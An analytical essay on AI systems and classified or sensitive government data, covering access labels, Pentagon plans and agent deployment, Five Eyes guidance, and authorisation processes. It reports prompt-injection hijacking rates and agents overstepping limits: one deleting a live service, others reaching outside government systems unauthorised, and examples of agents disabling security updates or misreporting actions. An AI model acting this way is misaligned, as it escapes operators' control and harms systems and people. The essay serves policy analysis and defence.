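Training removes this separation. It adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its output, and no list shows which numbers came from which document. If an agency trained a model on documents d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>n</sub>, the cautious label for the model would be

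L(model) = L(d<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ L(d<sub>2</sub>) ⊔ … ⊔ L(d<sub>n</sub>).

The model inherits the highest level and every category in its training data. If it were trained on the three documents above, its label would be (top secret, {Gulf, China}). That label is stricter than any of the documents' labels, and neither Rana nor Tom could use the model.

The executive order predates today's language models and doesn't mention weights, so this extends its rule for documents with several sources. It may be stricter than necessary, since a model doesn't memorise everything it was trained on. But the agency would have to know what the model can't reproduce before it could lower the label, and if the agency fails to extract a secret in testing, that doesn't prove nobody else can. Mistakes would also be hard to undo. An administrator can remove a misfiled report from a library in minutes, but removing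 its influence from a trained model might require retraining from an earlier copy.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, some models already worked with classified data, for example to analyse targets in Iran, but only used it to answer questions. Training would put intelligence such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models themselves. Earlier training contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data.

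The plan included several safeguards. Training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such a model could respond more accurately and in more detail to situations that resemble past events the public doesn't know about. With retrieval, a model can read a report on one such event, but it might not learn the patterns in thousands of them.

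The safeguards mainly protect the data from outsiders and from the companies. Critics of training on secrets also worry about users inside the government. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." An Iraq analyst could ask for the real names of informants in Asia. Raymond has a commercial interest, since his company, Unstructured, prepares documents for retrieval systems. Emily Harding, also a former CIA analyst, who studies defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said, "Feed it enough, it knows too much," but added that with too little data it can't do its job.

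A Pentagon official told German that the department wanted AI tools at "all classification levels", but declined to answer questions about the timeline or the software architecture. That leaves the compartment problem unresolved, because the architecture would determine what a trained model had learned and who could query it.

The department could train a separate model for each group of users. With n categories there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations at each level, so ten categories would give 1,024. An agency would need models only for the combinations its staff hold, but even a few dozen would be expensive to train and update. It would be more practical to train on material that all the intended users may see and keep the rest in separate libraries. This would lose some of the benefit of training but largely resolve the objection about compartments.

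### Need to know when one model has many users

Even with retrieval, the need-to-know test is difficult to apply. A model that serves thousands of people has no job of its own, and the information it needs changes with every question. If an agency decided that the model needed everything any user might ask about, the test would exclude almost nothing.

The agency can instead apply the test to the user and her current task. When Rana asks a question, the assistant should search only what she is allowed to read. Otherwise, the assistant becomes a confused deputy like the one in the benefits office.

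When an analyst has to ask a colleague for a report, the colleague can ask why she wants it. This method loses that check, because the retrieval system only tests whether the report is in a library whose boundaries somebody set in advance. Rana may have access to 5,000 Gulf reports because she might need any of them, but in a normal week she reads thirty. Her assistant could search all 5,000 for one question, and the system would allow every read. An agency that wants the old protection would have to record the purpose of each task, limit how much one session may retrieve, or send unusually broad searches to a person for review.

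### When harmless items add up to a secret

Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate items don't, and that meets the usual test of damage to national security.

A naval base might keep unclassified records of food orders, fuel deliveries and cancelled leave. Each set reveals little by itself, but someone who combined them could work out when a ship will sail. People have always been able to do this, though it took time and some idea of what to look for. An AI assistant with access to all three sets might do it by accident while answering a user's question about why the canteen was so busy.

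Bell–LaPadula doesn't catch this. Combining three unclassified labels gives

(unclassified, ∅) ⊔ (unclassified, ∅) ⊔ (unclassified, ∅) = (unclassified, ∅),

although the answer might deserve to be secret. The formula gives the right label only if a combination never reveals more than its parts. Reviewers can't check every combination in advance either, since thirty documents have more than a billion possible subsets.

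An AI assistant has no authority to classify its answer. Under the order, an employee who produces something she believes needs classification, but who lacks the authority to classify it, must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency. The agency has 30 days to decide, but the assistant's answer has already appeared on her screen, perhaps on an unclassified system. The risk is widespread. According to the War Department, 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, in its first five months.

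Agencies can list known dangerous combinations of information in their classification guides and stop assistants from searching the relevant collections together. That would cover the ship example if someone had identified the combination beforehand. It would not stop an outsider from assembling the same information from published material.

### Over-classification

All of these controls depend on the labels being roughly right, and many people inside and outside the government think they often aren't. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper calls over-classification rampant and argues that it deprives the public and lawmakers of insight into what the government does.

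The Pentagon's own documents support much of this criticism. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an August notice stating that hundreds of officials make original classification decisions with outdated software, which leads to high error rates and frequent over-classification. It also mentions a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that outdated procedures cause incorrect classifications and trap vital data.

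Appeals are slow as well. A government panel that gives final rulings on classification disputes had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline.

An AI assistant can make over-classification worse, because one excessive label may raise the label of a whole answer. If one document in twenty were over-classified (an illustrative figure) and the errors were independent, a session that reads twenty documents would have a 64% chance of including at least one over-classified document (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64). Users who keep losing access to harmless answers will be tempted to paste the material into a less restricted tool.

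The order's remedies for over-classification haven't been enough. Defenders of the system can point out that, besides the rule for doubtful cases, the order lets people with access challenge a label without retribution. The White House's *Making Classification a Two-Way Street* promoted the order as a response to over-classification, but nearly seventeen years later the Pentagon still reports the problem as frequent.

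A better defence is that the two kinds of error do different harm. An excessive label delays work and keeps information from people who need it, including allies, but an official can correct it later. Nobody can take back an informant's name once an adversary has it. Software also needs something to check before it releases a document, and a label provides that, with a responsible official and a stated reason behind it. These are good reasons to make an AI system obey the labels, but much weaker reasons to treat a label as a measure of risk. The compilation problem shows that an unclassified label can be misleading too.

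The Pentagon hopes AI can improve classification labels. Feinberg's memo ordered, within 180 days, a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force, as ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. The rollout had begun by 24 November, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

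The phrase "authoritative reference" could mean a database of decisions that officials have made, or a system that makes the decisions. The second meaning would be hard to reconcile with the executive order, which gives original authority only to officials.

Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human labelling errors, and that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that AI could misclassify documents faster, and that secrets could leak through allies with weaker security. Faster declassification might give adversaries more information to piece together.

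Agencies would face a further risk if they used ACME's labels to decide what other AI systems may read. An agent that can edit a document could then influence the label that controls access to it, which is close to the pattern Parisel calls decision manipulation. A hidden instruction in the document might do the same. Having an official confirm every proposal to lower a label would reduce that risk, but the official might not read closely because 140 million pages are waiting.

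## The arguments for restricting access and the objections to them

The risk of an irreversible leak is a good reason to keep AI systems away from secrets, but it gives a company no reason to restrict an agent that handles no secrets and only pays invoices.

The most detailed official case for restricting agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026. The agencies come from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The two American agencies are CISA and the National Security Agency.

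### The Five Eyes guidance

The agencies sort the risks of AI agents into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more permissions than its task requires, or an attacker steals its identity | A calendar assistant can see everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The deployer connects or sets up the parts insecurely | An attacker moves from a support agent to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
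| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in a way nobody intended, or misreports its actions | An agent with the goal of maximum uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent makes up a result and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents make an error together while processing payments, and scattered logs hide where it began |

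To illustrate privilege risk, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a company that lets an agent manage procurement approvals and write to suppliers. To save time, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions, all of which are now available to the attacker, to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because every action carries the name of a trusted agent.

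A reviewer who rated each tool separately would probably have approved the one that failed, because the danger came from the permissions of the agent using it. But the scenario is invented, like the others in the guidance. The agencies give no incident counts or failure rates, so their categories rest on expert judgement about what could happen.

The agencies base their two main rules on these risks: organisations should give no agent broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want organisations to expect surprises and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards and testing methods mature.

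Four arguments support rules like these, and each has a premise that critics can reasonably attack.

### Nobody can undo a disclosure

1. Once an outsider has learned a secret, its owner can't make them forget it.
2. An owner who wrongly refuses access can grant it later.
3. When one mistake is permanent and the other isn't, an uncertain owner should risk the one she can correct.
4. So an owner who doesn't know whether access is safe should refuse it for now.

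Premise 2 is misleading when delay does permanent harm. A Pentagon team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. If that work involved removing an intruder from a network, refusing the agent would give the intruder another 85 hours there, which could not be undone.

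Defenders of the argument can reply that the owner should compare the two losses. Suppose that a safety check would prevent a leak but delay the work at a cost of c. If p is the probability of a leak without the check and L is the loss it would cause, the check is worthwhile when

c < pL.

If an action had a hypothetical 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a £10 million loss, the owner should accept a delay that costs up to £10,000 to avoid that risk. An irreversible loss is large because no later correction reduces it, but it is still finite, and in an emergency the harm from waiting can exceed the expected loss (its probability times its size). The argument therefore justifies waiting in routine cases but allows exceptions when somebody can name the harm that waiting would do.

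An owner can easily underestimate L, because an AI system may disclose conclusions that nobody gave it. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security products, gave a military example similar to the one about the naval base's food and fuel records. In it, a system could combine separate, well-protected data on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments to work out which units are likely to struggle over the next 60 days.

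### Unreliable agents should hold few permissions

1. An agent can harm only what it can reach, directly or through people and programs that act on its output.
2. Nobody can yet predict reliably how an agent will behave in a new situation.
3. When a deployer can't predict an agent's behaviour, it should limit the harm the agent could do.
4. So deployers should give unreliable agents few permissions.

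Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes two cases that show why the first premise matters. An agent that ran a vending machine for the Wall Street Journal bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". An Amazon Web Services agent called Kiro reportedly deleted a software service to upgrade it, without having to ask anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage. Both agents chose absurd methods, but the vending machine agent could presumably waste little except its own budget, while Kiro could delete a working service.

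Critics can object to premise 3 that permissions limit an agent's usefulness as well as the harm it can do. Kiro couldn't have upgraded anything without some power to change it. Let W(G) be the worst harm an agent can do with a grant G, and B(G) the most good. If a second grant G′ includes everything in G, then

W(G) ≤ W(G′) and B(G) ≤ B(G′).

An agent with no permissions at all would be harmless and nearly useless.

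But reducing harm doesn't always reduce usefulness. Removing a permission that the task doesn't need can lower W and leave B unchanged, as when a company stops its update agent from deleting firewall logs. A deployer has to choose between safety and usefulness only after it has removed every unnecessary permission, and even then it has options besides refusing access. Kiro's deployer could have let it change the service but required a person to approve any deletion. Least privilege therefore withstands the objection fairly well. The agencies' limit to low-risk tasks is harder to defend, because it rules out whole tasks as well as unnecessary permissions.

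### Strangers can direct agents that read their material

1. To be useful, many agents have to read material that strangers can write, such as emails and web pages.
2. A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in that material.
3. So a stranger can sometimes direct the agent.
4. A stranger who directs the agent gains the use of its permissions.
5. So a deployer shouldn't give such an agent any permission that it couldn't tolerate a stranger using.

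An optimist might doubt premise 2 because models resist most attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the company Gray Swan AI, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model sometimes failed, but only 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This seventeen-fold difference suggests that developers can train away much of the weakness. An optimist could add that offices let clerks open the mail even though clerks sometimes fall for forged letters.

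This comparison is flawed because an attacker can easily try again. With a 0.5% chance each time, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.63). This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and a deployer may notice repeated ones. Automated attackers in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) succeeded far more often than human ones on the same test, so the competition's rates are not an upper limit.

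Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can be fully prevented. The Record mentions a proposed solution, but its author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". If the only complete fix makes agents much less useful, deployers will want to apply strict limits selectively. An agent that reads only files written by trusted staff can reasonably have more permissions than one that opens letters from claimants.

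### A supplier may be untrustworthy

1. A deployer can't fully inspect the model, tools and other parts that it gets from suppliers.
2. Anyone who controls one of those parts can influence how the agent uses its permissions.
3. A supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, may use that influence against the deployer.
4. So a deployer should keep sensitive resources from an agent unless it has good reason to trust the suppliers involved.

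The Five Eyes agencies warn that attackers can publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of legitimate tools, and that some tools load new code while running. Compromised parts can be very hard to find because deployers have a limited view of what happens inside an agent.

A deployer could answer premise 2 by running the whole system on a closed network. The supplier then can't receive data or send commands, so its honesty matters less.

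A closed network protects secrets well but offers much less protection against a model that gives distorted advice or writes insecure code, because such flaws can arrive with the model. Every update also brings in new material from the supplier. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) asks for the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to examine each one.

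This conclusion should still be limited, since nobody can prove that a supplier will always be honest. The department's agreements with eight AI companies make it less dependent on any one of them but increase the number of companies it has to trust. Suspicion can also be a pretext for punishing a company over something else, which matters most when a government bans a supplier by law because it distrusts it. A deployer that excludes a supplier should be able to say which part of the system it distrusts and what that part could do.

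### Whether the low-risk limit is workable

If the benefits office followed the agencies' second rule literally, it would have to stop using its assistant. Claimants' medical notes are sensitive, so no agent could read them, however few permissions it had. The rule against broad access would let the office keep the assistant, which has permission for only a few specific operations.

The agencies don't seem consistent about limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They acknowledge that agents already work in defence and critical infrastructure. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. Their conclusion recommends beginning with low-risk tasks, which sounds more like a first stage than a permanent limit. CISA's (2026) notice about the guidance repeats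 the warning about broad access but leaves out the limit on tasks.

Governments have already gone beyond the guidance. On the day it came out, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on classified networks, Breaking Defense reported. In the announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*, the department said its staff had already deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform.

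Staff built many of those agents with Agent Designer, a Google tool that creates an agent from a description of what they want. Breaking Defense reported that they had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, less than five weeks after launch. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggested that analysts could use agents to turn images of CUI, which is sensitive by definition, into memos. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that after unclassified networks "we'll get to classified and top secret".

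A Pentagon official defended the agents by saying that their Impact Level 5 (IL5) authorisation shows they meet rigorous security controls. But an Impact Level rates the computing environment, not the individual agents in it. Staff were designing roughly 3,000 new agents a day there, and it is hard to see how anyone could have checked each one's permissions.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent's risk depends on more than whether it handles sensitive data. Some of the most popular Pentagon agents draft after-action reports, which may contain sensitive details, but a person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. An agent that restarts a public website handles no secrets but can take the site offline. A ban on using sensitive data would stop the report-drafting agents and allow the one that restarts the website, even though drafting reports seems less risky if the reviewer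 does the job properly.

For a defence ministry, then, the limit probably isn't workable as written. A restriction on combinations of access would fit the arguments better. To steal a secret through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that can read the secret, read the attacker's material and send something out. A deployer can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of these abilities and leaving the other two in place. The agent could still distort a report or delete a file, so the deployer would need separate limits on what the agent can change. The agencies' simpler rule still makes sense for a small organisation with nobody able to check such combinations.

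### The case for moving faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) made the fullest official argument for speed in the strategy he sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026. He describes military AI as a race and argues that because commercial models improve quickly, a force that takes years to approve a model will always be using an old one. He adds that the United States has operational data from two decades of combat that no other military can replicate, but that this data is worthless if its own staff can't use it. He also believes small teams learn more by putting tools into the field and collecting feedback within days than by planning everything centrally.

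He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. His orders place the burden of justification on those who refuse access. For example, officials who deny a data request must justify the denial within seven days.

Andrew Mapes, then acting deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, argued that avoiding risks isn't safe because it creates a real danger that adversaries will overtake the United States. He said the military couldn't take five to ten years to bring in something new. According to DefenseScoop (2026), another official pointed to staff shortages after the department lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme.

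The time savings can be large. Besides the cyber workflow, the Pentagon team's leader told a conference about an agent for the FIFA World Cup task force that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the builders' own figures for two tasks, and they exclude the time needed to correct mistakes. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI and that the quality of the work was still unclear. By September, more than 1.7 million of the roughly three million staff had tried GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, which answers the doubt about take-up but doesn't show whether the work is good.

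Hegseth asserts how the two risks compare without estimating either. He also says that the United States already leads its adversaries, and a short delay does less harm when the lead is larger. The race can also be a reason for caution, because a hurried deployment could leak secrets that help a rival.

His point about learning is stronger, because an organisation that never uses agents won't find out how they fail in its own work. But the Five Eyes agencies recommend phased deployment, which starts with little access and adds more as the results come in. That would provide much of the same experience at lower risk.

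Supporters of speed and supporters of restriction are partly arguing about different things. Mapes objects to slow decisions and the agencies object to broad access, so a department could satisfy both by approving narrow access within a week. The two sides do conflict when a commander wants an agent to have broad access immediately and nobody has had time to work out which permissions the agent needs. Hegseth's strategy favours granting that access, which may sometimes be right in a war, but urgency is a much weaker reason to give broad access to an agent that drafts staff reports.

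### When staff turn to unapproved tools

Staff may still use AI if their office refuses access to an approved agent. If the benefits office turns off its assistant, the clerk may paste a claimant's notes into a chatbot on her phone, where the office's access matrix has no effect.

Most of the survey evidence on this comes from organisations with something to sell. The main figures are in Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), and HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* and *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

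| Survey | Commercial interest | People surveyed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Google, an AI vendor, sponsored it | 3,335 public servants in ten countries | Where approved tools were scarce, 64% of enthusiastic users had used personal logins and 70% had used AI without their manager knowing |
| BlackFog | Security vendor | 2,000 employees in Britain and the US | 49% used tools their employer hadn't approved |
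| Lenovo | Computer vendor | 6,000 employees in twelve countries | Up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department |
| Resume Now | Commercial careers site | 1,020 employees | 76% used AI tools they had found themselves |

The results range from a third to three quarters partly because the surveys asked about different things. A tool that an employee found herself isn't necessarily one her employer forbids. The Public First figures also cover only enthusiastic users in poorly equipped workplaces, who are a fraction of the sample. Public First recruited about 300 people per country from online panels whose members choose to take part for a small payment, according to its *Methodology*.

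Such panels may attract people who already like technology. Public First found that 74% of public servants used AI. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports a lower figure from Gallup, a polling company that doesn't sell AI or security tools. Gallup found that in late 2025, 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year. The populations differ, so this doesn't prove that Public First's figure is too high, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about vendor-funded percentages.

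None of these figures shows that refusing access causes unapproved use. Testing this would require comparing similar workplaces with and without a ban, or the same workplace before and after one. Some staff may not know they are breaking a rule. In a survey that the Hoover Institution described, 51% of public-sector respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and another 9% said it had none.

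Some evidence still suggests that the lack of an approved tool contributes to unapproved use. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools itself, blames slow government procurement and easily available consumer products. TechIntelPro, apparently citing the BlackFog survey, reported that 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their employer offered no approved option. It also reported that 51% connected unapproved tools to other work systems, which is more worrying than using a chatbot alone because it can give an outside tool continuing access.

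A simple comparison shows when refusal might fail. Let h<sub>a</sub> be the expected harm per employee from an approved tool, h<sub>u</sub> the harm from an unapproved one, and q the share of staff who would switch to the unapproved tool after a refusal. If approval would end unapproved use entirely, refusal reduces harm only when

q × h<sub>u</sub> < h<sub>a</sub>.

If the unapproved tool is three times as harmful and a third of staff switch to it, refusing to approve a tool doesn't reduce the overall harm. The case for refusal is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because some staff will keep using unapproved tools even after one is approved. The surveys don't measure q. The comparison supports giving staff an approved tool with narrow permissions and explaining what they may put into it. It doesn't support giving that tool all the access staff ask for, because an approved agent that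 can read every case file could easily do more harm than the clerk's phone.

### Unauthorised access in 2026

In 2026, developers disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems, including US government systems, without authorisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

The few cases confirmed by these disclosures show that agents can access resources their operators did not direct them to use. They also strengthen the premise that nobody can reliably predict an agent's behaviour, since developers know their own systems better than any customer does.

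The incidents developers disclose can't show how often agents go astray, because developers can disclose only what they notice and may not disclose all of that. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need the total number of sessions in which an agent could have gone astray. In addition, an office assistant with four tools may behave very differently from a developer's most advanced model.

Even a long period without known incidents would leave a lot of uncertainty about how often breaches occur. When n independent trials produce no failures, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the Pentagon had found no serious breach in its first 1.1 million agent sessions, that limit would be about 2.7 breaches per million sessions. At the 180,000 sessions a week that the Pentagon reported in April, a rate that high would mean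 roughly one breach a fortnight. The calculation also depends on officials noticing every breach, and in the procurement scenario the logs looked normal throughout.

The hijacking competition doesn't fill this gap, because its rates are successes per deliberate attack. To get a rate per session, a deployer would have to multiply them by the average number of attacks its agents meet in a session, which few deployers are likely to know. So p, the probability of a leak, remains largely a guess. The owner can estimate L more confidently by listing what the agent can reach and judging how much harm losing each item would do.

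## How governments approve an AI system for sensitive networks

Before a US agency can run an AI system, a named official must accept the risk in writing, even though nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that the system will leak secrets or misbehave. This decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO), and federal agencies need one for every information system, from payroll databases to chatbots. They follow the Risk Management Framework, a procedure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that predates today's language models.

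### ChatGPT's route to a Pentagon network

The military version of ChatGPT took almost seven months to get from announcement to launch. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that the chatbot would join the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that in June the company expected to launch in early July. "ChatGPT Mil" launched on 31 August, when the Department of War said it was accredited for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing, which may explain the delay.

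Agencies rarely publish their authorisation files, but the framework takes every system through the same steps. The official responsible for the system, known as the system owner, begins by listing the kinds of information it will handle. She rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity (accuracy) or availability as low, moderate or high. A chatbot for drafting staff papers might get the security category

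SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}.

A system that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) must be rated at least moderate for confidentiality. It is also rated for integrity and availability. Civilian agencies apply the highest of the three ratings to the whole system, so a system rated moderate for confidentiality is moderate overall if neither of the others is higher. National security systems keep the three ratings separate. The ratings mostly describe the data, so a chatbot that summarises a file and an agent that can also email it could easily get the same category.

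The category determines a starting list of security controls, such as rules on who can have an account and how long the system keeps its logs. The civilian cloud programme's older list for moderate systems had 323 controls. The owner can adjust the list but must record why. Some of the conditions on ChatGPT Mil are public. Fortune (2026) reports that the service keeps data within its own environment and that the data isn't used to train OpenAI's models.

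An assessor independent of the project then reads the documents, interviews staff and tests the controls. Many of these tests have a clear result, since an account without permission either opens a file or doesn't. A test of a model's resistance to prompt injection produces a rate instead, and the framework sets no pass mark for it. The assessor can report that 5 attacks in 1,000 succeeded, but someone else has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

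The authorizing official, a senior government employee, decides whether to approve the system and answers for the consequences. She receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a list of unfixed weaknesses with a date for fixing each one. Her staff can prepare all of this, but she can't delegate the decision. In the Defense Department she has four main choices.

| Decision | Effect |
|---|---|
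| Authorization to operate | The system may run, normally for up to three years |
| Authorization with conditions | The system may run while its owner fixes listed weaknesses by set dates |
| Interim authorization to test | The system may run for a limited time, for testing only |
| Denial | The system may not run, and must stop if it is already running |

The department's announcement of ChatGPT Mil gives the accreditation level but not the name of the official who signed, the full conditions or the expiry date.

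### Refusals and appeals

An authorizing official can refuse approval, and so can anyone whose agreement the project needs earlier, such as the data owner or network manager. The framework gives a supplier no right of appeal. The system owner can fix the weaknesses and apply again, or ask a more senior official to intervene. A company can challenge a contract award in a bid protest, but that tests whether the agency followed procurement rules, and winning wouldn't oblige an official to accept a security risk.

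This seems right, because an official who is accountable for a breach must be able to refuse approval. But a badly reasoned refusal can stand for months if nobody senior takes an interest, and the Pentagon's leaders think that happens too often.

### FedRAMP and provisional authorizations

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration runs, lets civilian agencies share one assessment of a cloud service instead of each repeating mostly the same work. An official at each agency must still sign an authorization to operate (ATO) before the service can run on that agency's network, although under a 2022 law, agencies must presume that the FedRAMP assessment is adequate.

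The Defense Department's version is the provisional authorization. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network infrastructure, assesses a cloud service against FedRAMP's requirements plus extra military ones, and authorises it for a particular Impact Level. "Provisional" means that each military organisation still needs its own ATO before it puts data into the service.

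The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in January 2024 that agencies and cloud companies estimated their FedRAMP costs at tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Costs at the top of that range could keep a small AI company from selling to the government at all.

FedRAMP launched a new process called 20x in March 2025 to speed up its work. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* explains that 20x replaces long document reviews with automated checks and evidence of security outcomes. It has four certification classes. The counts in this table are as of early November 2026 and come from FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

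| Class | Older equivalent | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | none (new entry level) | 7 full |
| B | low | 12 pilot |
| C | moderate | 1 full, about 14 pilot |
| D | high | none |

ChatGPT has one of the Class C pilot certificates. Perplexity has the only full one, for its Enterprise and API Platform. Perplexity was sued by Amazon over its shopping assistant, but the certificate has no bearing on that dispute because FedRAMP assesses how well a service protects government data, not how the company's other products use other people's websites.

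According to FedRAMP's blog, more than 17 months passed between the announcement of 20x and its first Class A (entry-level) certificate. Most of that time went into designing the process, so the figure doesn't show how long one product takes. The queue opened in August 2026 and the first certificate followed on 25 August, which suggests that a well-prepared company can get one within weeks. Nearly 100 products were in the queue by November, and their progress will be better evidence of how long certification takes.

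GSA also offers agencies a shared platform called USAi, where they can try several models without arranging everything themselves. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, GSA's Ryan Palmer says USAi spares agencies "monthslong" ATO processes. He was promoting a service that had just started charging, but the time saving is plausible for the same reason as FedRAMP's.

Shared approval also means that a flaw one agency misses can reach every agency that relies on its review. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. Two independent reviewers would both miss it only 4% of the time, but if the second agency accepts the first one's work, the chance stays at 20%. The real difference is probably smaller, because reviewers who use the same checklist tend to miss the same things. It still makes sense for agencies to share the routine checks on data centres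 and encryption, and to use some of the time they save to test what the model will do with their own data and tools.

### White House rules on civilian use

An authorization to operate (ATO) deals mainly with security. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, which added rules about the effects of AI on people. The memo applies to civilian agencies and excludes national security systems. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety.

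Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and give people affected a way to contest a decision. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must justify the waiver in writing. If a system doesn't comply and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it for that purpose.

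If the benefits office's assistant belonged to a US agency, these requirements would probably not apply while it only drafted reports for an auditor. They would apply if the office let it recommend which claimants should lose their payments, even if its permission to read the case records hadn't changed. Claimants have the right to contest a decision, but a supplier whose product fails the tests has no similar right.

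A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It tells agencies to write contracts that bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. ChatGPT Mil is subject to a similar condition.

### The Pentagon's orders of January 2026

In his strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth orders the Pentagon to eliminate "blockers" to authorisations to operate (ATOs), testing, certification and contracting. He keeps the ATO but orders "rapid ATO reciprocity", meaning that one part of the department should quickly accept an authorisation another part has already granted.

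He also tells the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute and refer other obstacles upward for immediate resolution. Hegseth has called the team behind this work a "barrier removal SWAT team", according to Air University. The board can't waive the basic duty to protect federal systems in proportion to their risk, because Congress has put that duty into law. Many of the forms and testing steps come from the department's own instructions, and those look much easier to waive.

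A project team can, in effect, use the board to appeal a refusal, but nobody can use it to challenge an approval that looks reckless.

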